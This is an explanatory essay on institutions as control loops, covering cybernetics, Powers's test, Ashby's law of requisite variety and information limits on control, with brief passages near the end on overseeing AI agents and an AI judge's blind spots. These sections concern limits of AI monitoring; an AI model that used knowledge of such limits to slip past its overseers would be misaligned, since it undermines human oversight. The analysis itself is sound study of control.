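# Institutions, Markets and AI Laboratories as Control Loops

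## What a control loop is, and what it means to call an institution one

A control loop senses some state of the world, compares it with a goal, and selects and carries out a response, which changes what it senses next. The usual example is a thermostat that controls a room's heating. Since the 1940s, engineers, biologists and social scientists have applied the same description to much larger things, such as a ministry that watches unemployment and adjusts its spending, a market in which a shortage raises the price, a scientific field that drops results nobody can repeat, or a company that tests an AI model before releasing it. Calling an institution a control loop is a claim about what it does, and the claim would be false of an office that collected reports for decades but never changed anything in response.

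### The parts of a loop

A heater and a thermostat set to 20°C form a control loop. The temperature of the room is the controlled variable, the quantity that the loop in fact holds near some value, and 20°C is the goal. A sensor measures the temperature. The thermostat compares the reading with the goal, and if the room is too cold it turns the heater on, which is the response. An open window is a disturbance, meaning anything outside the loop that pushes the controlled variable away from the goal. There is a delay between the window opening and the room warming up again, because the air around the sensor has to cool, the heater has to warm up, and the heat has to cross the room.

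How strongly the loop responds to a given error is its gain. Suppose that the heater, instead of switching on and off, gives off heat in proportion to the error, and that the room loses heat in proportion to the difference between inside and outside. Write K for the gain, k for the rate of loss, and let it be 0°C outside. The temperature T settles where heat in equals heat out:

K(20 − T) = kT

The room settles at 16°C if K is four times k, and at 18°C if K is nine times k. It never reaches 20°C, because the error would then be zero and the heater would be off. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary that accompanies Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook on feedback, states that a proportional response does not by itself force the error to zero, but a response that also adds up past errors does. Similarly, an office that assigns extra clerks to a queue in proportion to its length,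 and withdraws them as the queue shrinks, can work exactly as designed and still have a permanent queue.

Three verbs cover these parts when the loop consists of people. To sense is to gather information about the state of the world, through reports, prices, experiments or inspections. To select is to choose one response from several. To correct is to act to reduce the gap between the state and the goal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) divides the loop in nearly the same way, into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and adds that an organisation need not complete the loop for every reading. A company may collect figures for years before making a single decision to enter a new country. It may also look at the figures and decide to do nothing, which still completes the loop once. The comparison with the goal comes between sensing and selecting, and is easy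 to overlook because an institution can keep producing figures long after people have stopped comparing them with a target.

### Open and closed loops, feedback, and loops inside loops

A heater on a timer has no sensor, so it runs from six to eight each morning whatever the weather. Engineers call this open-loop control, which *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020), a set of lecture slides, describes as making a plan and carrying it out. The slides use a car's cruise control as their example. With the throttle fixed at a setting that suits a flat road, the car slows down on a hill. A closed loop measures the speed, compares it with the speed the driver wants and opens the throttle further when the car is too slow. Much of what governments do is open loop in this sense. A legislature passes a subsidy, the treasury pays it out, and nobody checks whether the thing it was meant to increase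 has increased.

Feedback is the part of the closed loop in which the results of action come back as input. Negative feedback shrinks a deviation, as the thermostat does, while positive feedback enlarges it. This happens when a microphone picks up the sound of its own loudspeaker, the amplifier makes it louder, and the microphone picks it up again. The terms don't mean good or bad. A bank run, for example, is positive feedback because each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors a better reason to withdraw. FBSwiki lists two drawbacks of negative feedback. It can make a system unstable if it is badly designed, and it carries errors from the sensor into everything the system does.

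A control textbook from Pearson distinguishes regulators, which hold a quantity steady, from tracking or servo systems, which follow a moving target. Usually another loop moves the target. A householder who gets a heating bill and turns the thermostat down to 18°C is running a goal-revising loop, a slower loop that changes the goals or rules of a faster one.

Institutions consist of loops nested in this way, several layers deep. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company. The company sets routes and schedules, while the driver runs a smaller loop of his own, watching the road and steering. Because the company can't control the driver directly, it changes his surroundings through rules about what he may do and a bonus for hitting a delivery target, so that his own decisions tend to serve its goal. The main difference between nesting people and nesting machines is that a driver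 already has goals of his own, whereas a thermostat takes whatever setting it is given.

### Two kinds of selection

In the thermostat, the ministry and the delivery company, something or someone in charge picks the response. A response can also win out because it survives and others don't. If ten bakeries open in a town, each with its own recipes, prices and opening hours, and four lose money and close, the town's bread will probably be closer, on average, to what people will pay for. No one chose this result. Customers chose which loaves to buy, and creditors chose whether to extend a loan.

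Markets select by survival because selecting by decision requires someone with the authority to choose and enough knowledge to choose well, and for most products nobody knows in advance which version will work. Trying many versions and letting the failing businesses close substitutes for that knowledge. Science has the same problem, with the added difficulty that nobody can fully describe the goal beforehand. As Chin and colleagues observe, a mathematician may set out to prove a theorem without knowing which one. A research community can also pursue goals without a central point of approval. Editors and funders decide about individual papers and grants, but the field's beliefs depend on which results other people keep using.

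The two kinds of selection fail in different ways. A decision-maker can be mistaken, badly informed or captured by a special interest. Selection by survival stops working when no new variants can enter or when something keeps the bad ones going. It also corrects the population without correcting its members, so the four bakeries did not learn anything. And it favours whatever helps a variant survive, which may be good bread or a connection on the licensing board.

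### Coal mines and the sociotechnical system

The loops in a workplace run through both people and equipment. The term for such an arrangement, "socio-technical system", comes from British coal mining. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that the idea arose in 1949 at the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on human relations. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training there as a researcher, returned to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found men in a new seam, the Haighmoor, working in small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. Elsewhere, mechanisation had split the work into single tasks, with one man on each and supervisors to coordinate them. Productivity in the Haighmoor was high and absence was low. Trist concluded that the social and technical sides of a mine had to be studied together, because results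 depended on the fit between them, and he proposed treating a work organisation as a socio-technical system. The regional coal board, which was tightening managerial control at the time, refused to let the research continue.

The institute later found a place in the Durham coalfield to make the comparison properly. *Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, describes two coalfaces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and set of jobs. The goal at both was to complete a three-shift cycle of cutting, filling and moving forward every day. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each responsible for one task and paid for that task alone. On the other, which the researchers call composite, 41 men formed a single team, rotated through the tasks and shared one pay packet equally.

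| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles behind schedule at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Working time spent on tasks outside the cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Shifts missed through absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Weeks run without losing a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |

Both faces had similar disturbances, such as a broken roof or a stopped conveyor, but different people corrected the delays. When the composite team fell behind, it sped up or did the most urgent tasks first, and men who finished early went on to the next job. On the conventional face, a group that finished early had to stop because the next job belonged to someone else. Only management could correct a delay there, by paying another group to finish the work and sending in reinforcements. Most of the extra work on that face was work that one group had made for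 another, and since the men were paid for it, nobody had a reason to prevent it.

The figures come from two coal faces that the researchers chose because they were extremes. The raw tonnage exaggerates the gap, because the conventional face had poorer haulage and the composite face had thicker coal. As a share of what each face was estimated to be able to yield, before any allowance for haulage, output was 67% on the conventional face and 95% on the composite one. Pay and job rotation also changed together, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. The comparison does show that two quite different control loops can use much the same machinery, so they can't be distinguished by listing their equipment.

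Fred Emery, Trist's colleague, wanted to use the term "sociotechnical system" more narrowly, only for organisations that depend directly on material means for their output. This would exclude organisations whose business is norms, power or the social structure itself. It has since become common to use the term more broadly, for people, machines, rules and infrastructure that work together so closely that none can be understood alone. A tax authority with its databases and a stock exchange are both sociotechnical systems in this broader sense.

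### What stays when the people leave

Many control loops depend on particular people and end when those people leave. A loop that outlasts its members relies on roles, records, rules and equipment. A role defines which reports a new member reads and what they may do about them. Records let them see whether the error they inherited is growing. Rules specify how to respond to a given reading, so new members do not have to work it out again, and equipment fixes part of the sequence physically, as a conveyor does. Governments are the clearest example. As Chin and colleagues note, later generations inherit existing departments and fill the posts with whoever is available.

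Trist gives an example of a loop with weak carriers. In 1953 his colleague A. K. Rice suggested to workers at the Calico Mills in Ahmedabad, India, that a group of men might take charge of a group of looms. The next day they came back with their own scheme. It did better than expected and spread through the company, and the workers stood by it when political agitators threatened their families. The sheds with automatic looms kept the method, but the others slid back to the old way of working after the training lapsed and new middle managers arrived who knew little about the arrangement. Enthusiasm was enough to start and defend the loop, but not to pass it on to people who had not been there.

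A change in pay rules can also be enough to dissolve a loop, even when the workers and the material they work on stay the same. According to Trist, self-managing mining teams in the East Midlands broke up within a year or two after the regional union negotiated special pay for the men who operated new equipment and management added bonuses for other classes of worker.

### From steersmen to management

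The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the general study of such loops in *Cybernetics* (1948), after the Greek word for a steersman. He studied control and communication in animals and machines, and treated both as the use of feedback to steer towards a goal. In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, made the idea more exact by asking what a regulator must be able to do to keep certain variables within bounds despite disturbances. His best-known answer, the law of requisite variety, is roughly that the regulator's responses must be as varied as the disturbances it has to counter. Karl Deutsch brought the approach into political science with *The Nerves of Government* (1963), which treats government less as power than as steering. He asked what an engineer would ask about a gun-laying system, including how heavy a state's load is, how long its lag and how large its gain.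 Stafford Beer, who had worked in the steel industry, founded management cybernetics around the same time, and in the early 1970s tried to apply it to Chile's national economy.

How much of this survives is in dispute. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Cybernetics* (1996), a notebook entry he still updates, judged that the field had dissolved into others. He argued that control works quite differently in animals and machines, and that neither resembles the mechanisms at work in a society. What they share, he wrote, is very general, such as "there is feedback" and "you need an information channel", and everyone already knew it. In 2021 he called this a little harsh, because he had overestimated how far people had absorbed such ideas where they were useful. Both judgements seem right. Calling a ministry a feedback system explains nothing about it until someone names the variable, the sensor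 and the response, but people who run ministries do forget to check whether the information channel exists.

### What being in control requires

Control requires more than a working loop. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that someone wants. They exclude goals that would come about anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. They also exclude luck, so a lottery winner did not control winning.

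The definition distinguishes the entity, which sets the goal, from the system, which the entity uses to achieve it. With a thermostat, the two are separate, because the householder sets the temperature to 20°C and the device maintains it. In institutions, they overlap. A teacher sets goals for a class and is also part of the means of reaching them. In the Apollo programme, the United States set the goal of landing on the Moon, and up to 400,000 of its people were part of the system that achieved it.

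Four conditions have to hold. First, the entity must be able to set and reset goals, dropping those that have become impossible or pointless. Second, the system must have a working loop. Third, it must have requisite variety, which Chin and colleagues take to include speed and strength as well as the number of responses. A heater too small for a blizzard lacks requisite variety, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. They count only the variety that a system will use, so a powerful heater that its owner never allows above half power counts as a weak one. Finally, the goals of the parts must be aligned with the goal of the whole, at least where they meet. For example, a driver's goal of learning the guitar matters to a delivery company only if he practises on his route.

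Alignment and variety often conflict. A company that makes its drivers follow detailed rules gets fewer surprises from them but also fewer solutions when a road is closed, so more control at one level can mean less at another.

The definition is hardest to apply where no one set the goal. Chin and colleagues allow an observer to infer a goal from behaviour, and say that the field of mathematics has the goal of discovering mathematical truths although nobody gave it one. They concede that such attributions are rather subjective, and they leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to context. This matters little for a company with a board and a written target, but in a market or a scientific field an observer could pick a goal after the fact to match whatever happened, and then almost anything would count as being in control.

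## How to tell whether an institution really regulates anything

Anyone can draw almost any institution as a circle of arrows, because information goes in, decisions come out and the world is different afterwards. But some of the arrows may stand for connections that don't exist. Stafford Beer's work in Chile included CyberFolk, a proposal to put a dial in every home so that citizens could show how satisfied they were with a policy or a televised speech. A diagram of this plan would show a closed loop between a people and its government. Mueller, in *Control*, objects that the plan left out how a turn of the dial would lead to a law or a decision, and whether officials would have to take any notice. To find out whether a loop exists, it is better to disturb it and see what happens than to draw it.

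### Powers's test

William Powers, an American control theorist, devised a test for finding out what a person or an animal is controlling, and it works in much the same way for an institution. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, gives the central idea. If there is a clear route by which a disturbance should move some variable, and the variable hardly moves, something is probably opposing the disturbance. The full test has five steps:

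1. Guess which variable the institution holds steady.
2. Work out how far a given disturbance would move that variable if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance, or wait for one, and measure how far the variable moves.
4. If it moves much less than expected, look for the action that is opposing the disturbance.
5. Block that action, and check that the variable now moves about as far as it should without opposition.

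Suppose a benefits office takes ten working days to answer an application. It receives 100 applications a day and can process 100 a day. Then a factory closes, and 150 applications arrive each day for twenty working days. If nothing counteracts the surge, the backlog grows by 1,000 applications, or ten days' work, and the wait rises to twenty days. If the wait rises to only twelve days, something has offset four-fifths of the surge's effect. Managers may have authorised overtime. If they ban overtime during the next such surge and the wait climbs to twenty days, overtime was what limited the increase the first time.

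If the wait stays at twelve without overtime, the guess about the response was wrong, and the guess about the variable may be wrong too. Perhaps the clerks return incomplete forms and start the clock only when a complete one arrives. The office would then be holding its recorded waiting time steady while applicants waited longer.

The fraction of the disturbance that gets through measures how strong the loop is. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, multiplies the change in output per unit of input by the change in input per unit of output, and calls the product the loop gain. It is negative when the action opposes the disturbance. If it equals −G, then

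movement with the loop = movement without it ÷ (1 + G)

The benefits office lets a fifth of the surge through, so G is 4, the same as for the heater that could only keep a room at 16°C when the goal was 20°C. When Powers asked people to hold a moving marker still on a screen, G was typically at least 30, and only about 3% of the disturbance got through. If the variable moves as far as it would have without the institution, there is no loop. If it moves further, the institution is adding to the disturbance, which is positive feedback.

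Kennaway adds the condition that the disturbance must be small and slow enough for the loop to handle. Ten thousand applications in one morning would overwhelm the benefits office and make it look as if it regulated nothing. Researchers also cannot close a factory to see what a benefits office does, so they have to use disturbances that happen anyway. For the last step, they need a strike, a hiring freeze or a court order that happens to block the response.

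### Friedman's thermostat

Most evidence about institutions comes from records of what happened, and these records are easy to misread when a control loop works well. The economist Nick Rowe calls this problem "Milton Friedman's thermostat". In a blog post quoted in The American Prospect, he imagines a passenger who knows nothing about cars watching a skilled driver hold a steady speed on a hilly road. The pedal and the road both go up and down while the speed stays the same, so the passenger wrongly concludes that neither pedals nor hills affect speed.

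The same thing happens with numbers. Let d be the yearly shock to employment in a region, in thousands of jobs, with a standard deviation of 10. The government estimates each shock with an error e, which is unrelated to d and has a standard deviation of 1. It then creates or withdraws jobs to cancel its estimate. Its response u and the resulting change in employment y are

u = −(d + e)

y = d + u = −e

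The variance of employment falls from 100 to 1, so the programme removes 99% of it. The correlations, however, are

corr(y, d) = 0

corr(y, u) = 1/√101 ≈ 0.10

corr(u, d) = −10/√101 ≈ −0.995

Employment is uncorrelated with the shocks and almost uncorrelated with the programme. An economist who regresses employment on the number of jobs created gets a slope of 1/101, and might report that creating a thousand jobs raises employment by about ten, when it actually raises employment by a thousand. If the government believed the economist and closed the programme, employment would swing ten times as much.

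People produce nearly the same figures. *The Nature of Robots Part 4* (Powers, 1979) describes an experiment with three markers on a screen, each moved by the same handle and by its own hidden disturbance. The subject chooses one marker and holds it still. The correlation between that marker's position and the handle is typically around 0.1, while the correlation between its disturbance and the handle is 0.995 in magnitude, even though the subject can't see the disturbance. The subjects were practised and the disturbances slow, so these figures show good control, which a ministry will rarely come close to.

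Rowe argues that adding the hills to the regression doesn't help, because pedal and hill move together perfectly. This is true if the analyst knows only what the driver knows. An economist who knew the true value of every shock in the example could recover the programme's full effect, since y is exactly d + u. But partial knowledge helps little. If the economist can measure the sources of 90% of the variance in the shocks and includes them in the regression, the estimated effect of a thousand jobs rises only from ten to about ninety. Similarly, in Kennaway's simulation, the action plus the whole disturbance was identical to the controlled variable, but when he left out a tenth of the disturbance's variance, the correlation between the sum and the controlled variable fell to 0.13.

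The correlation between a policy and its target would be near zero if the policy did nothing, but also if it worked almost perfectly. The correlation can even have the wrong sign. A driver who underestimates a hill presses the accelerator too little, so the car slows down as the pedal goes down. A city that hires too few police when crime rises will have more police and more crime at the same time.

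Better evidence comes from policy changes unrelated to the disturbance, such as a lottery for places on a programme or a clerical error that sent money to the wrong district. It also comes from cases where the response reaches its limit. Rowe's example is a hill so steep that the car slows down even with the pedal to the floor, as one would expect if the pedal had been keeping the speed up all along.

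A strong correlation between response and disturbance can mislead in another way. Powers gives the example of a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head and which turns its head to follow an insect. The angle of the head matches the angle of the insect exactly because any bird that keeps the insect in the centre of its view has to turn by that angle. The match follows from geometry, so we learn little from it about the bird, including whether its nerves are finely calibrated. Similarly, a graph of a government's spending against the shocks it cancels mainly shows what it costs to create a job, and little about how ministers decide.

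Strictly speaking, the employment programme isn't a control loop, because the government measures the shocks and not employment. Engineers call this feedforward. Kennaway's simulated controller senses only the controlled variable, yet it produces the same pattern. Its action had a correlation of 0.002 with the variable and −0.999 with the disturbance. An unmeasured disturbance distinguishes the two arrangements. Feedforward lets it through in full, whereas a loop that senses employment opposes it whatever the cause. Kennaway notes that a thermostat turns down the furnace for a candle just as it does for warm weather.

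*The Fed's Thermostat* (Friedman, 2003) argues that a control loop for American inflation came into being in the mid-1980s. It compares inflation before then to the temperature of a room without a thermostat in a changeable climate, and inflation afterwards to the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good one. The disturbance was velocity, the rate at which money changes hands. While velocity rose, from 1988 to 1997, the Federal Reserve held money growth to 3.2% a year. When velocity fell, it let money grow by 7.5% a year. Inflation stayed low throughout.

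This looks like steps three and four of Powers's test, with the decades before 1985 serving as the case where the response is blocked. One weakness is that economists calculate velocity by dividing total spending by the quantity of money, so if spending grows steadily, slower money growth appears as faster velocity by arithmetic alone, whichever moved first. Friedman also reports that central banks in several other countries improved at about the same time, whether or not they had announced an inflation target, and he credits a change in economic theory. But a period of milder disturbances worldwide could have produced the same charts, and ruling that out would take a measure of the disturbances that doesn't depend on the money supply.

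### Other reasons why things stay the same

A variable can be stable through inertia, without anyone regulating it. If every school closed for a year, the share of adults who can read would barely fall, because most of them learned long ago. It would fall a long way if schools stayed closed for thirty years. Kennaway distinguishes control from passive stability with the examples of a nail, which keeps a thing in place without being a control system, and a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom without drawing on any source of energy. With inertia, there is no opposing action to find in step four and nothing to block in step five.

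Regression to the mean can make an institution seem to have corrected a problem that would have shrunk anyway. Suppose a city has many identical junctions that each average ten accidents a year, with the number varying by chance. In some years a few of them will have sixteen. If the council puts cameras at those junctions, accidents at each will probably drop to about ten the next year, as they would have without cameras. The council could test whether the cameras work by installing them at a random half of the worst junctions and comparing the two halves.

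The records may also be selective. A lender might report the share of borrowers who pay on time but move anyone who stops answering letters to a separate file. It can then report the same high share every year while more and more people default. Tracking everyone who borrowed in a given year, including those moved to the separate file, would reveal the rise in defaults.

### The objection that society has no single goal

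Mueller argues that attempts to apply cybernetics to society went wrong by treating it as a machine or an animal. An organisation is somewhat like a machine because it is supposed to have a definite objective, but a society contains many people and organisations with conflicting aims, and nobody steers it. Callahan (2013), in *Targetting NGDP III*, makes a similar point about a central bank that targets total spending. Creditors want spending to be lower and debtors want it to be higher, and both can act on their own. He compares this to a house with a thermostat and scores of residents who want different temperatures and who open windows and run space heaters.

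Powers answers the charge that feedback is a mechanical idea forced on living things. The engineers who built automatic controllers in the 1930s had to study what human operators did, such as keeping a meter at a set reading, and then copy it, so the machines were modelled on people. This answer does not address the conflict between goals.

Conflicting goals can still produce a controlled variable. Suppose that one resident wants the house at 24°C and runs a heater in proportion to how far the temperature is below that. Another wants 18°C and runs a cooler in the same way. Ignoring losses to the outside, the temperature T settles where the two efforts cancel:

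K(24 − T) = K(T − 18)

The temperature settles at 21°C, which neither resident wants. Both machines run all day, and because both respond to a draught, it changes the temperature half as much as it would with one machine. If the cooler reaches its limit, the temperature will start to drift towards 24°C. An observer who applied Powers's test would find the house well regulated, even though both residents are dissatisfied.

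Taylor, in *Powers of Perceptual Control*, collects effects of this kind among larger groups. Adults who talk to each other and to a baby determine which language the child will speak, even if none of them intends to. But the combined actions of many people can also produce random fluctuations, as in Taylor's example of a share price. So the number of goals doesn't determine whether a control loop exists, and each case needs its own test.

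Mueller's objection is much stronger against claims about society as a whole, because nobody has said which variable a society holds steady. He also cites the historian Eden Medina on Beer's larger project in Chile, for which real-time data on most of the economy "remained a pipe dream", so that loop lacked a sensor. Mueller accepts that institutions and organisations depend on feedback, and the test can support only that smaller claim.

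### The objection about power

In the Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback*, the political scientist Margaret Levi replies to Dan Davies, who uses cybernetics to explain how large organisations escape accountability. She thinks he pays too much attention to poor communication and too little to power. Her example is the Colorado River. A 1922 compact divided the water among American states, and powerful farmers and cities pushed for dams and other costly works until the basin ran dry. The authorities ignored Mexico, weaker states, small farmers and indigenous peoples, and in her account continued to do so as the science improved and the damage became clearer.

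If an agency fails because it is badly informed, better information should change what it does, but not if it fails because the people with influence like the present arrangement. Levi's account of the Colorado River supports the second explanation, although it is a single case and she relies on one history of the river, *Cadillac Desert*.

Powers's test can also be used to study power, by asking whose supply stays steady when the river is low. If deliveries to large farms hardly change in a drought while those to small farms collapse, the authorities are regulating the large farms' supply rather than the health of the basin. Levi says nearly this when she allows that the system may have succeeded in getting water to those with the most clout. The test doesn't explain how they got that clout, which is a matter for political history. It also doesn't help an agency decide what to do when farmers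 and cities make opposite complaints. Levi points out that managers need some way to arbitrate between conflicting feedback, and anyone who draws a control diagram with a single goal assumes that this has already been done.

### Redescription and prediction

In the 1970s the sociologist Robert Lilienfeld and the philosopher David Berlinski attacked systems theory. Shalizi, in *Cybernetics*, thinks some of Berlinski's criticisms are good and others less so. One complaint against systems theories is that they redescribe things without explaining them, which is a fair criticism of much writing about feedback. Powers warned against assuming that all behaviour involves control.

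The description does more than rename things when it predicts something a rival account would not. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, lists one such prediction from Powers's theory, that there will be no reliable statistical relationship between input and output when a person holds an input steady. Someone who thinks of behaviour as a response to a stimulus would expect a reliable relationship.

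In some experiments, a rat gets a pellet of food for every n presses of a lever. If the rat is controlling its rate of feeding, it should press twice as often when n doubles. If the experimenter also gives it free pellets, the rat should press less, and it should stop when the free food alone matches its usual rate. Powers reports that both predictions agree with earlier experiments. Making these predictions requires only one measurement of the animal, the rate at which it feeds when nobody interferes.

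The same reasoning applies to a council that pays for 500 meals a day for homeless people. Its published figures will be the same whether it is controlling the total number of meals served or spending a fixed budget, until a charity starts serving 200 meals a day. If the council is controlling the total, it will then cut its own provision to 300. Otherwise it will keep paying for 500, and the total will rise to 700.

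Calling an institution a control loop only gives it a new name if the claim fits any outcome. "The housing market corrects itself" leaves out what is corrected, by how much and how soon, so a believer can count falling rents as the correction and rising rents as a sign that it hasn't arrived yet. A claim that could be proved false is that when rents rise by a tenth, builders add enough homes within five years to reverse half of the increase.

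## How much a regulator can correct

Powers's test measures how much of a disturbance a loop lets through. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a lower limit on that amount, and the limit depends on how many different responses the regulator has. Later results tie the limit to how much the regulator knows.

### Ashby's table

Suppose a flood has cut off a town, and a relief agency supplies it with food. Each week the town is short by zero to eight truckloads, so there are nine possible disturbances. The agency knows the exact shortfall, but its depot can send only zero, three or six truckloads. The table shows how many truckloads are still missing after the delivery, with a minus sign for a surplus and the best choice in bold.

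| Shortfall | Send 0 | Send 3 | Send 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | −3 | −6 |
| 1 | **1** | −2 | −5 |
| 2 | **2** | −1 | −4 |
| 3 | 3 | **0** | −3 |
| 4 | 4 | **1** | −2 |
| 5 | 5 | **2** | −1 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | **0** |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | **1** |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | **2** |

The town still ends the week zero, one or two truckloads short, and no other way of choosing convoys would reduce these three outcomes to two. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby proves this kind of limit for any table in which no column contains the same outcome twice, meaning that different disturbances give different outcomes when the response is the same. With three columns, a regulator can therefore get the same outcome in at most three rows, so nine rows need at least three outcomes.

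Ashby usually counts variety in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Division then becomes subtraction:

V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − V(response)

log₂ 9 − log₂ 3 = 3.17 − 1.58 ≈ 1.58 bits

A regulator needs twice as many responses to remove one more bit of variety. The law sets only a minimum for the number of outcomes left, and a regulator may do worse. In Ashby's nine-by-three table, even the best strategy leaves five outcomes because of how the useful entries are arranged.

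When some disturbances are more likely than others, entropy replaces the simple count. The entropy H of a variable is the average uncertainty about it in bits, so a town that is almost never short of food has a low H(disturbance). Ashby now assumes that, once the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. It follows that

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

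His derivation gives a stronger result, in which only the part of H(response) that depends on the disturbance is subtracted. If the agency drew lots each week to decide which convoy to send, its responses would have 1.58 bits of variety but would remove none of the uncertainty.

Stocks can absorb some disturbances. If the town has a warehouse that holds two truckloads and refills between weeks, a remaining shortage of zero, one or two truckloads doesn't affect what anyone eats. Ashby allows for this by subtracting a further log₂ k when up to k disturbances lead to the same outcome under a fixed response. Here k is three, and the minimum falls to zero bits. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this effect buffering.

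Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it concerns which arrangements of a rectangular table are possible. A study of the relief agency could therefore show that the agency's situation doesn't fit the assumption, as with the warehouse, but it couldn't refute the law.

### Taking in less or doing more

An institution that faces more variety than it can respond to can reduce the variety that reaches it or widen its range of responses. Stafford Beer called these attenuation and amplification. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for how companies might govern AI agents, describes his model of an organisation as layers that do both.

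A rule that allows only one kind of electrical plug reduces variety in the world, while a standard form reduces only the variety an office sees, because the applicants remain as different as before. If the form leaves out a difference that affects the goal, the office will treat unlike cases alike and may never find out. Leaving out an irrelevant difference does no harm, and *Design for Dynamic Fitness* (2026) notes in a study of city water systems that some variety is effectively noise relative to a given set of goals. But whoever designs the form has to decide beforehand which differences are noise. Limits on what is allowed have another drawback, since a rule that bans dangerous plugs may also ban a safer one that nobody had thought of when the rule was written.

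Beer's partial answer to over-filtering was an alarm that bypasses the layers that summarise everything else and goes to someone with authority. It works only for problems that somebody recognises as severe.

The incoming variety may also be smaller than it looks. Suppose ten streets beside a river can each be dry or flooded, which gives 1,024 combinations, or ten bits. If the streets lie at different heights and the water always reaches the lowest first, only eleven combinations can occur, or about 3.5 bits, and one gauge in the river is enough to identify them. Ashby calls such a regularity a constraint. Finding one takes research, but it doesn't require the council to ignore or forbid anything. Ashby also lists lowering the standard as a solution, though a somewhat trivial one. If the agency accepted a shortage of two truckloads, its three convoys would be enough.

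Discretion and delegation give an agency more ways to respond. A caseworker who may waive a deadline, arrange a visit or pay in advance can help applicants whom a single rule would not. But two people in the same position may get different answers, and the caseworker may use her discretion for her own ends. Checking every decision would limit both problems, but the checker would need nearly as much time and information as the caseworkers, so the agency would lose much of what it gained by delegating. Discretion also helps only as far as the caseworker knows which response suits which applicant, and without that knowledge it resembles drawing lots.

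More staff and machines don't always add variety. Ten clerks who follow the same rule can process more cases than one clerk, but they have no more responses to choose from. Often a regulator only needs the capacity to handle more cases. Ashby imagines a heated water bath that a draught may cool, sunshine may warm or a cold flask may disturb. Over 400 such events there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, but a machine can handle all of them with three responses, one for each kind of disturbance.

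*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a single audit can't be the only oversight of a fleet of AI agents, because it acts once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. The paper describes this argument as an application of Ashby's law, not a proof. That seems right, since nobody has counted the behaviours or the audit's possible responses. The conclusion also requires that later behaviour can go wrong in ways the audit did not already prevent.

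Ashby pushed the law further, reckoning that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was "just 1 man-power", despite claims that his control was total. He conceded that the claim still needed testing, and valued it mainly for being exact. The figure is plausible for decisions Hitler made in person, but it leaves out what officials did under general orders, when they supplied the variety needed to carry out his aims. How much of that counts as his control depends on how closely their own aims matched his, which a count of responses doesn't measure.

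### What a poor sensor costs

The relief agency knew the shortfall exactly, but most regulators know less. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound on what information about a system can add to control:

reduction with feedback ≤ best reduction without feedback + I(state; controller)

Each reduction is the fall in the system's entropy, in bits. The last term, called mutual information, is how much the controller's reading reduces uncertainty about the state. Each bit of information can therefore increase the reduction by at most one bit.

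Their simplest example is a system with two states and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. Imagine a caretaker who wants the lamp in a locked room to be off and has a button outside that toggles it. If both states are equally likely and he can't see the lamp, pressing the button leaves him as uncertain as before. Looking through the keyhole gives him one bit of information, which is enough to have the lamp off every time. An indicator that is right nine times in ten gives him 0.53 bits, and one that is right three times in four gives him only 0.19 bits.

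With a separate "off" button, the caretaker wouldn't need to know the current state, because pressing the button has the same result in both. A regulator with poor sensors should look for actions of this kind. A health service that can't tell which children will meet a virus can vaccinate all of them, though many would have been fine without it. Ashby's assumption excludes such actions, because under it no single response produces the same outcome for different disturbances.

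Where no such action exists, extra power to act can't make up for missing information. Ashby gives the example of a railway signalman in fog, who knows that there is fog but not where the trains are. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten divisions that can each manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers together can bring him 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the total. He can dictate orders at only 360,000 bits a day, so he couldn't answer every manoeuvre even with perfect intelligence. He would do better to find out which manoeuvres matter, or to let his officers respond to some of them without asking.

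*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) presents Touchette and Lloyd's result as a bound on a single action. For a series of actions, *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that only new information reduces the entropy further. If three departments send a minister the same survey, the minister gets only one survey's worth of information. Uncertainty can also grow by itself. Touchette and Lloyd show that in a chaotic system, where every available action spreads the uncertainty, a controller has to gather information at least as fast as the uncertainty grows. If the area where a fire might be doubles every hour, and the crew can do nothing to slow that growth without looking, they need at least one new bit of information an hour to keep their uncertainty from growing.

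A regulator that senses only its own results is also limited because, as Ashby points out, it gets its information from the errors it is meant to remove. The better it works, the less information it gets. For example, a fire authority that tracks only the number of fires can't detect bad wiring until it has caused some fires, whereas one that inspects wiring can act before a fire starts.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tests Ashby's requirements on an AI model that judges another model's answers. A score from one to five can carry at most 2.32 bits per answer, and the judge's scores carried 1.56. The measured effect of the feedback loop was −0.120 when the judge saw none of the constraints in the original instruction, +0.042 when it saw 63% of them, and +0.048 when it saw them all, so most of the gain came before the judge had complete information. The form of the judge's report also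 varied, from a bare score to free text and more structured formats. The results tracked the accuracy of the reports, not their number of bits. We should expect this from Touchette and Lloyd's bound, in which a longer report helps only if it gives more information about the state.

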